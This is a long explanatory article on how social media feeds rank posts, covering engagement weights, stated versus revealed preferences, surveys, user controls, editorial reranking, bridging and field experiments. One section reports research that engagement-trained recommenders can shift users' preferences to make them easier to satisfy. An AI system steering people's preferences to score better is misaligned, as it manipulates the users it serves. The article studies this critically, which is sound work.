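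Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed the mechanism. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to such "ragebait" and that X had since given it a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which he said had greatly reduced the problem. The boost is smaller in JOPR's reading of the code. When the reader and the poster of an original post follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight of 5, making it four times as large. No one outside X has published a measurement of the effect, and Engadget's reporter was still seeing plenty of ragebait.

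X's remedy is to narrow the proxy, on the reasonable assumption that a reply to a friend is more likely to be friendly. But the narrower proxy doesn't distinguish a joke between friends from a quarrel. With X's August weights for likes and replies, post A would score 0.30 if a stranger wrote it and 1.05 if a friend did, however bitter it was.

To learn how badly engagement and quality conflict on their own platform, curators need to show some members a random selection of permitted posts. The posts already in the feed can make the conflict look worse than it is. If a post reaches the feed only when its engagement and quality add up to a high enough score, any low-quality post there must have unusually high engagement, so the two will seem opposed even if they are unrelated among all posts.

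### How platforms choose the weights

In principle, a platform could calculate the weights that bring the most users back, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to do it. Experiments require many users and many months, and even five weights with three possible values each give 243 combinations. Existing records are easier to use but misleading, because frequent repliers differ from other users. If frequent repliers visit every day, it may be because they are enthusiasts, and showing other users more posts that attract replies would not turn those users into enthusiasts.

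So people still set many weights by hand, even in systems where a large model makes the predictions. xAI, which developed Grok, wrote of the 2026 version of X's algorithm that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", as quoted by helloai. A model derived from Grok makes the predictions in that version, but xAI's *x algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, still defines the final score as a weighted combination of them.

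*ReAlign*, a 2026 paper from the personal finance company Intuit Credit Karma, shows the same division of labour. In it, Yan and Li (2026), in *ReAlign*, train a model to write out a whole ranked list item by item, much as a language model writes a sentence. A second model scores each list by

R = Σₜ P(reader reaches position t) × V(item at position t).

Accounting for readers who leave after a post can change the order of posts even when their individual scores stay the same. With w = 0.5, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.47. Suppose that 40 per cent of readers close the forum after reading A, but only 10 per cent do after reading B. With A first, the list is worth 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.47, or about 0.83. With B first, it is worth 0.47 + 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.97, so B should come first because more readers stay to read the next post.

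The value V of each item, however, is again a weighted sum, and its weights are "manually specified". Yan and Li let training determine how much to rely on each noisy signal, but they leave the business to decide how much each signal is worth. They tested the system only on past data, so it is unknown how real users would respond.

Language models have also begun to affect how the formula scores posts. Mick reports that X uses Grok to label posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, the ranking no longer counts predicted replies to a post labeled as pushing people to reply. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick couldn't confirm that this rule is active. If it is, a post can lose its points for predicted replies because of Grok's label, even when the label is wrong.

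A language model could also score every comment on the forum for contempt. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought generative AI would likely be used to produce quality scores more cheaply. The curators would still have to choose the score's weight. Most of them couldn't say whether it should be 0.5 or 5, but they could say which of two posts should come first.

Each such judgement sets a limit on the weight. Preferring B to A means that w must be above 0.62. Now suppose the curators compare a lively exchange about chess openings with a worthy but dull essay:

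| Prediction | Chess exchange | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Reader likes it | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Reader replies | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Reader would call it worth their time | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Post is borderline | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The chess exchange scores 1.20 + 0.45w and the essay scores 0.15 + 0.79w, so the essay ranks higher when w exceeds about 3.1. If the curators want the chess exchange first, w must be between 0.62 and 3.1. A hundred pairs would narrow the range further. The engineers could then choose a value within that range and test it against a group that keeps the old ranking.

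The limits may contradict each other, with one pair requiring a weight above 4 and another a weight below 3. The curators should look at those two pairs again. They may have judged by different standards on different days, or they may be responding to something the formula leaves out, such as whether the people in a thread are answering each other or only performing for an audience. In the second case no value of w will work, and the forum needs to add a prediction of that quality to the formula.

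## Reading what users want from clicks, surveys and written requests

The forum's formula rewards posts for getting replies and for being what readers would call worth their time. These goals can conflict, because a reader may reply to a bitter remark about Quakers and later call it a waste of time. Researchers distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's behaviour, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Platforms have far more evidence of revealed preferences, since every visit produces it.

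### What each signal is evidence of

| Signal | What it measures | Who supplies it | How people can game it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and watch time | What held someone's attention | Every user, without trying | Authors write misleading headlines or delay the point of a video. | Whether the person was glad afterwards |
| Likes, replies and shares | A reaction that the user chose to make, usually in public | Mostly a small group of very active users | Authors beg for replies or provoke them, and groups coordinate their likes. | Why the user reacted, and what silent readers think |
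| Item-level surveys | An opinion about one post | A small random sample, minus those who skip the question | Outsiders can't choose when the question appears, but a platform can pick a wording that gives the answer it wants. | Nearly all posts, and any effect that builds up over weeks |
| "Not interested", mute and block | A wish to see less of something | A few per cent of users | Groups block or report opponents to reduce their reach. | The wishes of people who never open the menu |
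| Requests in the user's own words | A wish about a topic or a whole feed | Users who take the trouble to write | Authors could dress up posts to match popular requests. | Anything the user can't describe or hasn't thought of |

Even a deliberate action can be ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, perhaps because of the artist, the ceremony or the dress. A platform can use a survey to find out which. Surveys also reach people who are underrepresented in the other signals, because the platform chooses the sample at random.

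### A reader with two sides

Clicks alone don't show what users want, because people don't always do what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl. In their model, the platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay, so the problem can arise even when the platform isn't greedy.

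The model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. If a post appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to leave. The result depends on four numbers:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
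- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A visit has two phases. During the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, the reflective side gains v − W from each post. Then it has had enough, but the user keeps reading for as long as the impulsive side stays hooked. This adds p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W in lost time. Therefore

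posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective side also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if it expects the benefit to be negative.

Suppose a post on the forum is worth 2 to a reader and the alternative is worth 1.

| Version of the forum | q | p | Posts read per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
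| More absorbing discussions | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More bitter threads | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more bitter threads | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Both of the middle versions increase reading from five posts to eight, but one raises the reader's benefit and the other cuts it by more than half. The curators couldn't use the length of visits to distinguish them. In the last version, a visit would last almost 11 posts and leave the reader worse off, so the reader quits. An engineer who kept adding bitter threads would see reading time rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

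Moreish posts may also be good for the reader, since a post can be both exciting and good. If v rose steadily from 2 to 2.8 as p went from 0 to 1, the benefit would rise from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then fall to zero near p = 0.9. In that case, a forum that removed all moreish posts would leave its readers slightly worse off than one that kept some.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of data that could tell the two middle versions apart:

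- Ask people after a visit how worthwhile it was. If satisfaction rises with the length of the visit and then falls, the posts are probably valuable but also moreish.
- Ask how much they had wanted to read. In the version with more bitter threads, readers want five posts and read eight.
- Count how many people come back. Longer visits by fewer people suggest that the benefit is low.
- Suggest a break. Readers who are still interested will continue, while those who are merely hooked will often leave.

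None of these signals should become the target. For example, someone who never visits the forum has no regrets about time spent there, so the forum could minimise regret by driving everyone away.

Another assumption in the model is that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. This is disputable, because a person who asks for long essays and then watches quiz videos may be describing who they would like to be. Surveys and behaviour can both mislead, so it helps to compare them on the same posts.

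### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, made such a comparison in February 2023. They had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. Some took part several times, giving 1,730 pairs of feeds.

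For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether its author was expressing hostility towards the other political side.

| | Engagement feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets hostile to the other side | 44% | 37% |
| Political tweets expressing anger | 62% | 52% |
| Political tweets the reader did not want | 22% | 16% |
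| All tweets the reader did not want | 13% | 13% |
| All tweets the reader wanted | 65% | 63% |

People slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18. The engagement ranking selected angrier political tweets, and participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from that feed.

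Hostility may not fully explain why people rejected the political tweets. For left-leaning participants, the engagement feed roughly doubled the share of political tweets from the right, from 8 to 16 per cent, and some may have disliked hearing from the other side. About 77 per cent of participants leaned left, so their reactions dominate the averages.

The feed may not have been based purely on engagement either. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the engagement feeds, about one in twelve of the tweets that the ranking selected, and 151 times in the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues mention a press report, published at the time, that Twitter had artificially boosted his reach, which Musk denied. X has also rebuilt its ranking since, so the percentages describe the system of early 2023.

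The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. Hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed.

### What young adults choose for an ideal feed

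Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this gap in Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them more.

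This study can't show how common the gap is. The researchers wanted to interview people who had one, so they excluded four who didn't, and the final sample was only 20 people. The tasks may also have widened the gap, because one rewarded quick reactions and the other gave people a reason to stop and think.

The interviews give better evidence of what people want when they stop and think. Each participant arranged a feed from 15 posts for one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative. The participants' feeds resembled a ranking by engagement even less than random orderings did. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking.

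In the Twitter audit, by contrast, choosing by stated preference mostly removed tweets from the other side. One likely reason is that Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked their participants to design a feed for someone else. People may think a balanced feed is good for a stranger but not want one themselves. A forum will probably get different answers if it asks its members "What should people here see?" than if it asks "What would you like to see?"

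Four of the 20 participants built feeds similar to the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, one of them reasoning that a company wants people to stay as long as possible. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but chose attention-grabbing posts because they didn't know which sources were reliable. A survey can't reveal a preference for accuracy in someone who can't tell which posts are accurate.

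### Predicting answers to a survey

A platform can't ask users about every post, so it asks a few people about a few posts and trains a model on their answers to predict what everyone else would say. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such item-level surveys. One reported that the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically around 0.2, although better results were possible in some cases.

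The predictions account for 4 per cent of the variation in the answers, which is the square of the correlation. If the predictions and answers followed bell curves, the model would correctly pick which of two random posts a reader rates higher about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The other 96 per cent of the variation isn't all model error, since the same person might answer differently on another day.

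Weak predictions can still improve a feed that chooses from thousands of posts. Under the same assumption, the 10 per cent of posts with the highest predictions would get answers about a third of a standard deviation above average. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added a predicted "worth your time" answer to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

A correlation of 0.2 means that the earlier forum example was too optimistic. It gave the bitter post A a 0.30 chance of being worth the reader's time and the explanation B a 0.60 chance. If readers consider half of all posts worth their time, a well-calibrated model this weak would put most of its predictions between 0.4 and 0.6. With 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, and the same borderline estimates as before (0.40 and 0.02), A scores 0.60 + 0.05w and B scores 0.18 + 0.53w. B would come first only if w exceeded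 about 0.88, instead of 0.62. If the engineers kept a weight of 0.7, A would stay at the top because the forum can't predict survey answers well enough.

The wording of the question matters too. Several workshop participants reported that people often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it might anger others. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so it doesn't distinguish well between good posts and excellent ones. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through three kinds of good to "absolutely outstanding", which distinguishes more finely among good posts.

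The same model may also work better for some users or posts than for others, such as better for posts about cats than for posts about politics. The forum should therefore check its predictions separately for religious threads, where it most needs them. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with users staying long term, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

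### Settings that few people change

Settings let users say directly what they want to see, which seems to avoid the need for prediction. But most platforms at the workshop reported that only a few per cent of users used any control other than following accounts.

An unchanged setting is weak evidence of what users want, because many people evidently keep whatever the platform chose. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn this on themselves. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. One platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold with measures such as making them easier to find.

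Feedback from the few people who use controls is valuable. Facebook found in 2022 that users gave negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. It trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, to predict which posts other people would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 per cent and reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent.

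However, once a click on the X affects what other people see, users can abuse it. Users report or block accounts to help their own cause, both individually and in coordinated groups. Platforms respond by limiting how much such signals count, or by giving each user a trust score. The forum could let a member's "not interested" change that member's own feed immediately, but require similar clicks from members who usually disagree before it affects anyone else's.

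### Asking for a feed in words

A menu can't list everything people might want. At the workshop, some participants thought a generative AI assistant could help, because users could describe what they want in their own words. Others doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences, and pointed out that the assistant would need enough information about the posts.

Meta now offers such tools on Threads (Dear Algo), Instagram (Your Algorithm) and Facebook. On Facebook, users can add and manage topics for their Feed and for Reels, Meta's short videos. When they tap "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked, and they can answer in their own words. A language model interprets the answer, and the recommendations change during the same visit.

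The follow-up question partly answers the workshop's first objection, because it goes to people who have already pressed a button and requires only a little more effort. A written answer can also clarify what a tap meant. Someone who marks a post about a Quaker meeting "not interested" might not want to see posts about Quakers, posts about religion in general, or this author's long posts.

Meta doesn't say in its announcement how it handles requests that it doesn't want to fulfil, such as requests for extreme diet videos or for posts that Facebook would normally demote for coming close to breaking the rules. It doesn't list any requests that it refuses, or explain how much a request counts when it conflicts with what the user clicks on. Meta says it combines the text with everything it already knows about what the user enjoys, so a user who asks for less celebrity gossip but keeps opening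 it may continue to get some. Meta also gives no figures on how many people use the tools or whether they like their feeds better afterwards.

The forum could measure this for its own version. Suppose a member writes "less arguing about religion". The forum can count such arguments in the next 50 posts it shows the member to test whether the system followed the request. A week later, it can ask whether the feed has improved, to test whether the request described what the member wanted. It should also ask whether the request still holds, because an old request that the member has forgotten is no better than an old click at showing what they want now. One of Kim and colleagues' participants remarked that a user might feel liberal on some days and something else on others.

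### When the feed changes the preference

People learn what they like partly from what the platform shows them, and their reactions then help train the system that chooses what they see next. Treating any of these signals as a measure of preferences that already existed ignores this influence.

This loop can distort the evidence even if nobody's taste changes. Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which people rated unknown songs that a website ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became hits, but the hits differed between identical copies of the website, and a song's quality predicted its success poorly. On the forum, a thread may have many replies mainly because it was near the top when the first members arrived.

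Changes in taste are a deeper problem, because the system can succeed by changing what users prefer. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for example because more content exists for them. A system trained to maximise engagement over months therefore has an incentive to move people towards those preferences. This can happen without any intent to manipulate, because training favours whatever raises total engagement.

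They propose testing a new recommender for this before launch:

1. Train a model on past records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns how preferences develop.
2. Use the model to simulate how each user's preferences would change under the new recommender.
3. Simulate how they would change under a "safe" comparison, such as a feed of random items.
4. Measure how much worse the new recommender's choices look when the second set of preferences judges them.

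In symbols, the distance is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ],

where xₜ describes the item that the user chooses at time t under the new recommender, uₜ is the user's preferences at that time, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what those preferences would have been under the safe comparison. The product of an item and a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone with those preferences.

Suppose a new member has a mild interest in both chess and religious quarrels. After six months of a feed full of quarrels, she rates them 9 out of 10. If the feed had shown her random posts instead, she would rate them 4. The feed is excellent by her present preferences, but each quarrel it shows her adds 5, the difference between the two ratings, to the distance. A survey wouldn't reveal the problem, because she would honestly answer that the posts were worth her time.

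In the researchers' simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did so to a lesser degree. On the measure, the long-term recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the next-choice recommender, which scored 40 per cent worse than one penalised for shifting preferences.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on people's hostility towards political opponents over up to three months. That experiment couldn't detect changes that take years, or changes that affect everybody because authors adapt to the ranking.

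Using a random feed as the comparison is also debatable, because a random feed isn't neutral. On a forum full of quarrels, it would mostly show quarrels. The measure would also penalise the forum for leading a member to take up chess and enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues accept such false alarms for the sake of caution.

No simple definition of what users want seems to work when a platform can change their preferences. A platform that serves the preferences people arrived with can't respond when they learn something, but it can profit from changing their preferences if it serves their present ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for when it can influence the preferences used to evaluate it. It concludes that all eight may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

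### Aims that users did not ask for

Even if the forum measured every member's wishes perfectly and didn't change them, it might not reduce contempt. In the Twitter audit, a feed built from what people said they wanted still contained about as many attacks on their opponents. Some members of the forum may sincerely enjoy sneering remarks about Quakers that don't quite break the rule, and if so, a better survey would only confirm it.

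Curators may be tempted to look for a survey question that produces the answer they want. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A platform may reasonably use people's real opinions on that question. But if the forum's curators choose a question for the answer it produces, the aim is their own, and they should tell members that they are showing less contemptuous content, even to people who like it.

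Written requests make the conflict harder to avoid. If a member asks for the nastiest arguments about religion, the curators have to grant the request, refuse it or quietly ignore it. Ignoring it is the worst choice, because the member would think the control works, and the curators would never have to defend their decision.

Curators can sometimes pursue their aim with little effect on how well the feed matches what users want. Milli and colleagues tested a second version of their stated-preference feed that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those without hostility towards the other side, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. Ties were common because participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no". They said yes to nearly two thirds of the tweets, so on average about 13 of the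 20 were tied for ten places.

A finer scale would break many of those ties, and some readers would turn out to slightly prefer the hostile tweet. The curators would then have to decide how much reader satisfaction to give up for a less hostile feed, and they can't learn that by asking readers.

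## Ranking for editorial and social aims

If the forum's curators want less contempt in religious threads, whatever members say they enjoy, they have to turn that aim into a score themselves, in five steps:

1. Name the aim in terms that people could disagree about. "Less contempt" will do, but "a better community" won't.
2. Find a measure of it, preferably one that researchers have already tested.
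3. Have a model score posts on that measure.
4. Rerank the feed by the score, alone or as a term in the value function.
5. Find out whether people changed, as well as whether the feed did.

The last step needs an experiment, because a feed with fewer sneers may leave its readers' opinions of each other exactly where they were.

Reranking can change what people read because position steers attention. In *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 585 Reddit users looked at screenshots of ten posts, whose order the researchers rotated, and chose which ones to read. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being chosen by about 40 per cent, though participants rarely mentioned position as a reason. The move did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found the post. If the forum demotes a sneering post, fewer members will open it,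 but those who do will probably not think any worse of it.

### Scoring posts against a social-science scale

A societal objective function is a quantity that a system tries to raise or lower, built from a measure of something that matters to society. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) used a political science scale of anti-democratic attitudes, which other researchers had used in a study of 32,059 people. The scale's eight parts include dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other party.

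The scale measures people's attitudes through their answers to questions. To apply it to posts, Jia and colleagues asked how far a post would promote each attitude in its audience. Their coding guide gives each post 1 to 3 points per attitude. For dislike of the other party, a post starts with 1 point and gets another for partisan name-calling and another for emotion or exaggeration. The total across all eight attitudes ranges from 8 to 24.

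Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895). GPT-4 then rated posts using the same guide, and its total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ones. These figures show that the guide is clear, but not that a high-scoring post makes its readers less democratic. The researchers also identified some of the signs, such as emotion or exaggeration, only while writing the guide.

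Adding up the points is also a choice. A post that strongly supports violence and does nothing else wrong scores 3 + 7 = 10. A post with a little exaggeration about the other party and a hint of general distrust scores 2 + 2 + 6, also 10. Curators who think the first post is much worse need to weight the parts differently or handle support for violence with a separate rule.

To test the effect on people, Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to one of six versions of a mock feed or to no feed. Compared with ranking by engagement, putting the high-scoring posts at the bottom reduced dislike of the other party by 0.25 standard deviations, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. Neither change made participants less satisfied or less engaged. In a second experiment on 558 people, which used GPT-4's scores instead of human ones, the reduction was again 0.25. But the feed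 was entirely political, and participants read it for about seven minutes and filled in the questionnaire in the same session. The effect may not last or carry over to real feeds, which also contain posts about friends, sport and recipes.

### Shifting a recommender towards a target mix

An editor's aim may concern the mix of a feed, for example that crime stories shouldn't crowd out politics. No score for a single article can express that. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, present NAILS, which pushes an existing recommender towards a chosen mix without retraining it. It multiplies the recommender's probability that user u will pick item i by a correction:

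new score = p(i | u) × Σ_c [t(c) / p(c)] p(c | i).

Here p(c) is the share of the recommender's predictions that now goes to category c across all users, t(c) is the share the editor wants, and p(c | i) is the probability that item i belongs to category c. The program then rescales each user's scores to add up to 1.

Suppose the forum's recommender gives 50 per cent to religion, 30 per cent to chess and 20 per cent to local history, and the curators want 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The method multiplies religious posts by 0.6, chess posts by 1 and history posts by 2. A member whose own predictions are 80, 10 and 10 per cent ends up with about 62, 13 and 26. She still gets mostly religion, because the method adjusts her preferences instead of replacing them.

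The categories don't have to be topics. Suppose 30 per cent of the forum's recommendations go to contemptuous posts and the curators want 10 per cent. The bitter post A from the earlier example, which the classifier rates 0.40 likely to be borderline, gets a multiplier of

(0.1/0.3) × 0.40 + (0.9/0.7) × 0.60 ≈ 0.90,

and the explanation B, rated 0.02, gets 1.27. B gains about 40 per cent on A. If the recommender thinks that the reader is three times as likely to pick A, A still comes first, so setting a target doesn't guarantee that the feed will meet it.

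Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, using two targets. One was the mix of articles that editors had supplied as candidates, and the other was an equal share for every category. The researchers measured how far each reader's top ten was from the target, where 0 is an exact match. For the editors' mix, NAILS reduced the distance only from 3.80 to 3.42, while CaliRec, an older method that builds each list to fit the target, reached 0.50. Measuring each reader's list separately puts NAILS at a disadvantage, because it aims to match the target across the whole audience. When the researchers combined all readers' lists, NAILS came closer than CaliRec to the editors' mix but not to equal shares.

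Aiming for the editors' mix slightly improved the prediction of what readers clicked, whereas aiming for equal shares generally made it worse. The improvement doesn't show that editorial aims can be met without losing clicks, because the editors' mix is only what they published, and they may have run ten crime stories only because there were ten crimes to report. An editor who wants a mix further from readers' habits should expect to lose some clicks. How many is unknown, since the test used past data and no reader saw the new rankings.

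### Writing the aim into a prompt

Curators can also describe the aim in words and have a language model reorder the candidates. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, using the viewing histories of 97 American YouTube users. They gave each model summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched and of YouTube's 30 suggestions. In one prompt, they asked only for a good match with the history. In the other, they also asked for a wider range of topics and viewpoints, and told the model to demote conspiratorial or extreme political videos.

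The table gives the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above a video that was neither, for people with right-leaning histories. This chance was 0.48 in YouTube's own order, and 0.5 means that the ranking favors neither kind.

| Model | Match the history | Match the history, with the social aims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |

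All three models demoted problematic videos when instructed to, but the instruction to widen the range of viewpoints did not make the top ten more varied than YouTube's. The second prompt fitted the histories less well than the first, though at least as well as YouTube's order, which scored no better than chance on this measure. The figures depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels, and a check against human judgement found that 38 per cent of the videos it labelled problematic were not.

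A person who watches right-wing videos about abortion may be interested in abortion or in right-wing politics, and a prompt that asks for a match doesn't specify which to prioritise. Ghasemian and colleagues therefore built artificial viewing histories that covered one topic from one political extreme. The models then ranked videos that were either on the same topic from the opposite side or on another topic from the same side. For abortion and immigration, the models favoured videos on the same topic, even though these came from the opposite side. For elections, they tended to favour videos from the same side. Ghasemian and colleagues suggest that topic is a weaker cue for elections because election videos overlap so much with the economy, immigration and abortion. When all the videos to be ranked were on the same topic, every model favoured the user's own side, although the prompt didn't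 mention partisanship.

The forum's curators couldn't have predicted this from the prompt's wording. Given a prompt that asks for "posts like those the member reads", a model might show a critic of Quakerism some replies by Quakers in one thread and only replies by fellow critics in another. The curators would have to test the prompt with invented member histories like this one. The model's developer also limits what a prompt can do. When the researchers explicitly asked for partisan content, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of 600 requests.

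### Bridging and Community Notes

The methods described so far need someone to list the qualities of a good post. Bridging needs no such list because it favours content that people on opposing sides both approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes that add context to a post and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree have found it helpful.

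The core of the method is a formula that predicts the rating r that user u gives to note n, where 1 is helpful and 0 is unhelpful:

r(u, n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is the baseline, the rating that an average note gets from an average rater.
- i_u is the rater's leniency. Someone who approves of nearly everything has a high value, so their approval counts for little.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness.
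- f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

A program searches for the values that best predict all the ratings at once. Raters don't have to state their politics, because the viewpoint scale is whichever division best explains who agrees with whom. The decision depends on i_n, the approval that leniency and shared viewpoint can't explain.

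Suppose the forum adds notes of its own, and someone posts that Quakers don't believe in marriage. The raters are either believers, with a viewpoint of +1, or sceptics, with a viewpoint of −1. The baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and a note needs a helpfulness of 0.3 to appear.

| Note | Believers who approve | Sceptics who approve | Viewpoint | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
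| "Quakers marry in a meeting for worship, usually without a minister." | 90% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "Another smear from people who hate religion." | 90% | 10% | 0.40 | 0 |

For the second note, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for believers and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for sceptics. Shared viewpoint explains the ratings completely, so the formula attributes nothing to helpfulness and the note fails. If four fifths of the raters were believers, 74 per cent of all raters would approve of the note, and a majority vote would publish it.

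The formula rewards agreement rather than accuracy. A true correction fails if the sceptics reject it because it embarrasses them, and a note that repeats a myth can pass if both camps believe it. A single scale also captures only the main division, so a group that belongs to neither camp has little influence on what counts as common ground. The program can't judge a note until both sides have rated it, by which time many people may have read the post.

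It is less clear that bridging improves a whole feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of bridging that replaced political posts in people's feeds with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value. This had no significant effect on how the two groups felt about each other. However, the study relied on GPT-4o-mini to estimate, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates, so the result is weak evidence about bridging with real ratings.

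### Five rankings on three platforms

That version was one of five in the largest direct comparison so far. Stray and colleagues recruited American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, and 9,386 of them kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. The extension intercepted each feed before it appeared, sent the text to a server and displayed the posts in a new order. A control group saw the platforms' own rankings after the same short delay, so that a slower feed couldn't explain the results. The experiment ran for six months around the November 2024 presidential election.

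The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The polarisation index combined ratings from 0 to 100 with questions about having friends in each party. The table gives polarisation in standard deviations and time in minutes a day, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Method | What it did | Polarisation | Facebook | X | Reddit |
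|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
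| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that both parties were predicted to value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

With all five methods pooled, the polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States, two and a half years of which the change would undo. The drop in the index is significant at the 5 per cent level, but the change in the gap alone is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

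Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. These changes are not trivial, since participants used Facebook on their computers for only about five and a half minutes a day on average, and X for about three. The increase on X suggests that its ranking was not maximizing the time people spent there, so the company might lose nothing by making the feed less hostile.

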